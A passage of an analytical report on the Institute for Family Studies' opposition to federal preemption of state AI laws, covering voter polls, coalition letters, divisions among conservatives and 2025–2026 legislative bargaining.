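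In December the same pollster got nearly the opposite result for the Tech Oversight Project, an opponent of preemption. The project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 1,800 registered voters whether states should be able to pass AI laws to meet local needs, or should not be able to, so that companies don't face a patchwork of laws. Voters favored letting states pass laws by 57% to 24%. This suggests that IFS would still have found more opposition than support if it had mentioned the patchwork argument. However, the question did not offer federal rules in place of the state ones, and it followed one about technology executives dining with Trump.

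Demand Progress's *National AI Toplines* (2025) is more useful, because it contains several versions of the question in one survey. Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigned against preemption, had Tavern Research survey 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025. Tavern put some of the later questions to about two-thirds of them.

| Choice offered | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
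| States should be allowed to make their own AI laws, or should not | 52% to 35% for allowing them | 47% to 41% for allowing them |
| Keep the ban on state rules out of the NDAA, or don't block a policy that could increase innovation (with each party's arguments) | 48% to 30% for keeping it out | 44% to 32% for not blocking it |
| A federal minimum that states may exceed, or a single national standard that they may not | 53% to 34% for the minimum | 46% to 38% for the single standard |
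| If a federal standard passes, states may still add rules, or may not | 56% to 31% for letting them | 44% to 40% for letting them |

Voters as a whole sided with the states all four times. Republicans sided with preemption twice, once when Tavern Research named the two parties and gave their arguments, and once when it offered a single national standard. The sponsor opposed preemption, so it had no reason to want that result. IFS never mentioned Trump or the Republican Party in its June and November questions, so its results don't show what Trump voters think once they know that Trump wants preemption.

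The Annenberg survey is independent of both sides and drew on a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes it better evidence than most of these polls. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to choose the states, at 15% each. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, by 57% to 48%, although Pew Research Center (2025) had found them much less likely to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, by 36% to 54%. The Democrats in the Annenberg survey were presumably thinking more about which level of government should regulate AI than about who was running the federal government.

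People can want Congress to lead on AI and still want states to regulate it. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll from May in which 51% gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI and 39% gave the states a great deal. An earlier Fox News poll, covered by Balara (2025), had found little agreement on who should regulate. Floor preemption, a version of which IFS supports, best fits all these answers.

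### The candidate experiment

Disliking a policy is different from voting against somebody who supports it. Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect on votes with an experiment inside their December survey. They told each respondent about a candidate for the 2026 midterms, choosing the candidate's party at random, and gave the candidate one of three positions, also at random:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
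- limiting state regulation of AI
- speeding up permits for power generation for AI data centers

Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Each position's score is the percentage who answered "more likely" minus the percentage who answered "less likely".

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were about neutral on preemption, and in the states where Trump had done worst, they favored Republican candidates who supported it.

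Toscano and Stone call these "genuine causal estimates", which is only partly right. Because they assigned the positions at random, a difference between the scores for liability and preemption does come from the positions. But the score for preemption on its own depends on people predicting how they would react, which people are not good at. Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt". A voter who learns one fact about an imaginary candidate is also bound to give it more weight than in a real election, where the candidate has a record and an opponent.

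The red-state result also comes from fairly small groups. Dividing respondents by two parties, three positions, three groups of states and two political leanings makes 36 groups, averaging about 170 respondents each. The simple margin of error for a group that size is about 7.5 points, and it is larger for a difference between two percentages. The groups in red states were probably bigger because of the extra interviews there. But Toscano and Stone divided the country this way after noticing that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere, and patterns found this way often fail to appear in a second survey.

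They nevertheless concluded that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials". Their results contradict this, at least for a Republican seeking a primary nomination in a blue state. They also tested only two positions that favor the industry. Elsewhere in the survey, 35% of voters agreed and 21% disagreed with an unattributed quotation from David Sacks about cutting red tape to help American AI companies win. A statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about AI speeding up science did better, at 38% to 18%. Agreeing with a quotation is different from voting for a candidate, but a politician could campaign on either theme.

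It is more defensible to say that a Republican gains little by supporting preemption and may lose some support. Demand Progress asked voters directly and got a similar result. Among Republicans, 35% said they would be more likely to vote for a member of Congress who backed a ban on state AI laws, and 40% said less likely. Among all voters, 30% said more likely and 46% less likely.

Opponents of preemption tried the same approach against the sponsors of the Great American AI Act in May 2026. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), 53% of likely voters in Obernolte's district and 66% in Trahan's would be less likely to back a candidate who supported "watering down chatbot protections". Few people favor watering down a protection, and the sponsors would deny that their bill did so.

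### Support for regulation in general

Voters are much more consistent about whether the government should regulate AI than about which government should do it. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported that 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, wanted strict government regulation of AI. Their University of Massachusetts Amherst survey was from April 2025, before the House passed the moratorium. It did not ask about preemption, so it supports IFS's case for regulation but not its case for regulation by the states. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The result was lopsided even though the question, unlike the similar one IFS asked in September, did not mention suicides or state laws. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull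 (2026) reported in October that 64% thought so.

IFS also polled voters in May 2026, when the White House was considering a federal review of new AI models before release. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82% supported the review. IFS described it as a White House proposal, which may explain why support was higher among Trump voters (90%) than Harris voters (79%). When IFS left out the White House and asked about testing for particular purposes, 88% wanted tests for national security and 87% for the well-being of children and families, with no gap between the parties.

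Other pollsters found somewhat lower support when they offered alternatives or counterarguments. In an ARI poll covered in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted none. After the University of Maryland had respondents consider arguments for and against regulation, 79% favored requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use.

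In its May article, IFS contrasted federal safety testing with preemption, which it called "overwhelmingly unpopular with Trump and Harris voters". This is accurate for Harris voters, 70% of whom opposed preemption in November while 14% supported it. Trump voters supported testing by 30 to 1 but opposed preemption by less than 2 to 1.

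## Coalition letters and alliances on the right

IFS has few people working on technology, so it has lobbied largely by joining coalitions. Between June and December 2025, the institute or Toscano signed four open letters against preemption, alongside groups as different as Greenpeace and the National Association of Evangelicals.

| Date | Addressed to | Demand | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Leaders of both parties in the House and Senate | Strike the moratorium from the reconciliation bill | About 140 names, including IFS |
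| 30 June 2025 | Senate leaders and all senators | Strike the moratorium even in its softened, five-year form | More than 130 organizations, including IFS |
| 24 November 2025 | Leaders of both parties in the House and Senate | Keep preemption out of the NDAA and any other bill | 43 faith leaders, including Toscano |
| 5 December 2025 | President Trump | Do not sign the planned executive order; lead Congress to a federal standard | 22 organizations, with IFS listed first |

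### The signatories and their arguments

Four groups headed the first letter: Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance. The other signatories came from both left and right, including the NAACP, the teachers' union AFT and Public Citizen, as well as the socially conservative Center for Arizona Policy and Minnesota Family Council. The total is slightly inflated because the list includes entries such as "Social Psychologist and Author" that describe a person rather than an organization. The signatories' most practical argument was that a state that accepted the new broadband funds and broke the conditions could lose its earlier allocation too. They feared that states would avoid regulating technology at all rather than take that risk.

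Three days later the coalition wrote again to attack the compromise that Cruz and Blackburn had just negotiated. IFS signed again, as did the Future of Life Institute, which gave IFS a grant in 2025, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House would oppose the following February. The signatories made the same objection as Arnold and Bullock, that a law written about AI would fail the "disproportionate burden" test. They also pointed out that $500 million divided among the states was too little to tempt those that already had AI laws. Those states would decline the money and keep their laws, so the compromise would leave in place the patchwork its supporters wanted to end. The signatories' main example of a threatened law came from Blackburn's own state, Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act protects artists from AI imitations of their voices.

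The faith leaders said much less about chatbots. They argued that the people closest to a community usually understand its needs best, and that preemption would shut religious communities out of decisions about AI in schools, courts and hospitals. They supported a federal framework if it strengthened the states' role. Nineteen rabbis signed the letter, as did Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Mat Staver, who founded the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel.

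IFS published the December letter in *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025) and described the signatories as "several dozen major child safety advocacy groups". The published text lists 22, including IFS, and 18 of them had signed the letter of 27 June. The unions and civil-rights groups did not sign this time, which made sense in a letter to Trump, but Common Sense Media and Encode did. The signatories conceded that a patchwork of state laws might inhibit innovation and asked for a federal standard that would leave states free to act on future threats. They also cited IFS's November poll as proof that Americans oppose preemption by 3 to 1, without mentioning that the question was about a military spending bill. Trump signed the order six days later.

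### How others used the institute's material

Opponents of preemption on the left found IFS useful because it is conservative. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the institute beside the Teamsters union, Public Citizen and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The committee's Democratic minority evidently wrote the page, since it attacks "Republicans" even though Cruz chairs the committee. The IFS quotation warns that the ban would override many state laws against pornographic deepfakes. That exaggerated the effect of the House text but described the Senate draft more accurately.

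The Tech Oversight Project cited IFS twice in a list of reasons why conservatives "hate" the moratorium, once for its statement about putting the family first and once for its June poll. ARI relied on the November poll when it publicized the faith leaders' letter. In *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie wrote that majorities "across parties" rejected blocking the states, repeating the error about Trump voters in IFS's summary.

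IFS also reached the populist right directly. In May 2026 Cochrane appeared on *War Room*, hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. According to IFS's *Americans Back AI Protections* (2026), Cochrane said on the show that 82% of Americans support "mandatory safeguards". The poll had asked a narrower question, about the White House vetting AI systems for safety.

### The division among conservatives

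In late June 2025 three Republican senators, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky, wrote to Majority Leader John Thune asking him to drop the moratorium, according to an article carried by the Institute for Family Studies. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said he wanted to let the states experiment. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene called the provision a "poison pill" and said she could not vote for the bill if it came back with the moratorium still in it. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders also opposed the moratorium.

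Republican attorneys general had objected earlier. The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans 'Manipulated'* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 16 May, before the House voted. One Republican critic, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, made the federalist argument that Congress moves more slowly than technology and that states can test different rules in the meantime. He accepted that regulation shouldn't cripple American companies competing with China, but thought a ten-year ban went much too far. Arielle Del Turco of the Family Research Council, the evangelical lobbying group that owns The Washington Stand, argued against the moratorium by citing the dangers chatbots pose to children and vulnerable people.

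These opponents mainly share a distrust of large technology companies, though their reasons differ. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and a *War Room* guest, warned that AI would ruin conservative news sites that depend on advertising, and that AI companies could ignore Florida and Texas laws against censoring conservatives. IFS worries mainly about children. The allies also disagree about what should replace the moratorium. Johnson wanted no federal standard for the time being, whereas IFS supports Blackburn's bill, which would create a very demanding one.

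Cruz, Scalise and Sacks led the other side, with help from a large network of free-market groups. On 28 January 2026, 43 organizations signed a letter from Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group founded by Charles and David Koch. In the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), they asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. The signers included the Abundance Institute, Americans for Tax Reform, R Street and more than ten state-level think tanks.

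The signatories argued that conflicting rules raise prices for consumers and keep startups out of the market, and that the United States cannot accept this while competing with other countries. They also argued, on federalism, that if a few large states in effect make the rules for everyone, voters elsewhere have no say in them. A conservative in Texas might well object more to being governed by California than by the federal government. But this argument applies only to state laws that affect people in other states, unlike Utah's rule on advertising by therapy chatbots, which governs how companies treat people in Utah.

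Each side says the other is helping Big Tech. Free-market groups think complicated regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors, while IFS thinks large companies want preemption. The list of signatories supports IFS's view because it includes NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association, trade groups that represent many of the largest companies. Large companies wouldn't normally lobby to remove rules that protect them from competition. Still, a startup could benefit from preemption even if it didn't pay for the lobbying.

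The more important disagreement is about timing. Americans for Prosperity and its allies wanted Congress to stop the states first and write the national rules afterward, relying on existing general laws and federal agencies in the meantime. IFS wants the national rules first. IFS has the better argument, because state laws are the main reason the industry wants Congress to act. If Congress removed them, companies would have little reason to accept federal rules, and a temporary ban could easily be extended. In a spring 2026 Daily Wire article, *Big Tech Is Making Its Play And Your Kids Could Be Caught*, Hayden and Toscano quoted Amy Bos, a NetChoice vice president, on using a children's package "to get AI across the finish line". The industry would not need to make such an offer if it had already won preemption.

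Some conservatives took a position between the two camps. A June 2025 opinion article for Fox News opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws but called for Congress to block those modeled on California's and Colorado's, arguing that they hurt small companies and open-source developers.

By 2026, the Alliance for a Better Future, a new conservative group, planned to spend at least $10 million on protections for children, according to *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). IFS sits on its policy council with Heritage and the American Principles Project. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, had $100 million, and a new group backed by Sacks planned to spend another $100 million.

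### Bargaining over federal bills in 2026

IFS responded to the White House framework of March 2026 by praising its aims and disputing its reasoning. Hayden's April memo rejected the claim that state laws create a dangerous patchwork. The same month, Cochrane and Toscano welcomed Trump's promise to protect the "four Cs" (children, creators, conservatives and communities), and IFS called Blackburn's draft an excellent way to carry it out. This was a generous reading of a document that asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, but it let IFS oppose the administration's policy while claiming to support the president's wishes. IFS had taken the same approach in February in *The White House is wrong* (2026), which said Trump had signed the December order "at the urging of" Sacks.

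The institute already suspected that Republican leaders would offer child-safety laws in exchange for preemption. In November, Toscano and Hayden (2025) wrote in *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* that Congress should take up the two subjects in separate bills. They also objected that the House package's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) no longer included the duty of care, which would have required social media companies to design their platforms with children's well-being in mind. But they allowed that "narrow preemption" might be appropriate in a separate bill on AI.

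On 8 June 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating such a trade, and that Blackburn was leading the talks for the other side. The White House would support KOSA and measures against deepfakes, and Congress would preempt some state AI laws. Cochrane did not reject the deal outright. In *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, Mitchell (2026) quoted Cochrane as saying that preemption must be "scoped" to whatever protections the federal law provides, and that IFS would oppose anything broader. This position was softer than the one in November, when Toscano and Hayden wanted no link between the two subjects. Perhaps IFS trusted Blackburn more than it trusted House leaders.

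Cochrane's test is sensible, and other conservatives have adopted something like it. Joel Thayer's *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* calls preemption a bargain in which broader preemption requires broader federal protection. But the test is hard to apply, because a weak federal rule can cover the same subject as a strong state law. A bill could replace the state law with the federal rule, matching its scope but leaving children worse off. IFS presumably means that the strength must match as well.

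The White House seems to have floated terms that would fail the test under any interpretation. According to Mitchell's sources, officials briefed child-safety groups on options that included overriding state laws on age verification, parental consent for social media, and chatbots. IFS had campaigned for age-verification and parental-consent laws since 2022. A White House official told Mitchell that the White House had no position on these proposals and that the meeting was only preliminary. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that factions within the White House disagreed about how broad preemption should be.

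The trade also divided supporters of preemption. The R Street Institute rejected it, as did Loesel (2026) in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. People from both institutes had signed the January letter, but the institutes thought the online-safety bills would restrict free speech too much to be worth accepting in exchange for preemption. The trade had not produced a law by early December 2026.

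In March, a House committee approved a version of the KIDS Act, the House's package of children's legislation. Hayden and Toscano criticized that version because it would have replaced stronger state laws with a weak federal standard that states could not exceed. They also objected to a companion privacy bill that kept 13 as the age at which children can agree to data collection without a parent's consent. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had signed three of the same letters as IFS, urged the House to reject the package on 10 June.

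Later that month the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat agreed on a new version. POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval* reported that it let states adopt stronger protections and left out AI preemption. Those changes dealt with two of IFS's main complaints. EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) reported that the House passed the bill 267 to 117 on 29 June, still without a duty of care. Some opponents thought the change did not go far enough. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) quoted Cantwell saying that the bill's preemption language would have prevented recent lawsuits against social media companies. IFS's published criticism concerns the March version, and it seems to have taken no public position on the one that passed.

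IFS also seems to have made no statement on the Great American AI Act. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a letter against it from unions, consumer advocates and other groups. IFS may have stayed silent because the draft mainly concerned how companies develop models, while IFS cares most about how chatbots interact with children. The draft might also have come close to passing Cochrane's test, because it offered federal rules on the subject it took away from the states. But IFS had defended Utah's HB 286 partly for its rules on frontier developers, so it is unlikely to be indifferent to that subject.

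In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. IFS has asked for stronger duties on these companies, so a bill like this would force it to decide how much state authority to give up in return.

### What defeated preemption

No legislator or aide appears to have said publicly that IFS changed a vote. Toscano and Hayden have claimed that the moratorium failed "due in no small part" to the concerns of child-safety advocates. They have an interest in saying so, but they don't credit IFS alone.

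The final vote was 99 to 1, but the contest had been close. The parliamentarian had cleared the version tied to broadband money, so Republicans could pass it by simple majority. Its opponents needed 51 votes to remove it, because an amendment fails on a tie. Even with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul had written to Thune, and Johnson's public comments made him a likely fourth. If no other Republican defected, losing Blackburn to the compromise would have left the opponents one vote short.

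IAPP's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* calls Blackburn the "primary blocker" of the moratorium. Once she abandoned the compromise, the remaining Republicans had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. Greene's threat gave them another reason to drop it, because the House had passed the whole bill by a single vote.

It is hard to know why Blackburn changed her mind. She had posted the coalition's first letter on her Senate website, so she knew about it, and the second came the day before the vote, early enough to influence her. But her state's attorney general, Skrmetti, and Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. It threatened the ELVIS Act, and she had worked on children's online safety for years. Any of these could have been enough to change her mind. IFS was one of more than 130 signatories to the second letter, and the attorneys general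 had made similar arguments a month before IFS published its first poll on the subject. The institute's distinctive contribution was evidence about Trump voters, which might have reassured nervous Republicans, though none has said it did.

IFS's influence is even less necessary to explain why the NDAA attempt failed. This time supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside their party. They also sought support without publishing the text, which the Institute for Family Studies' *Deciding Our AI Future* criticized. Republican objections made passage harder still. The signatories of the December letter told Trump that Republican leaders had "agreed with us" that including preemption was unwise, but Scalise had conceded only that preemption would not go into that bill.

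The coalition then failed to stop the executive order, though it may have influenced its contents. The signatories had asked Trump to protect state child-safety laws, and the order directed officials not to propose preempting them. IFS later described this exception as a compromise with Trump voters. The White House had reason to make it even without the letter, because attacking child-safety laws would have been unpopular.

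The best evidence of the coalition's influence comes from supporters of preemption, who have no reason to exaggerate it. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, told Mitchell in April 2026 that including protections for children was the only way to win the child-safety coalition's support for preemption. A year earlier, the House had passed a moratorium that offered the coalition no new federal protections. The change suggests that child-safety groups had become enough of an obstacle that the industry was willing to make concessions to them, although it is impossible to separate IFS's influence from that of its allies.
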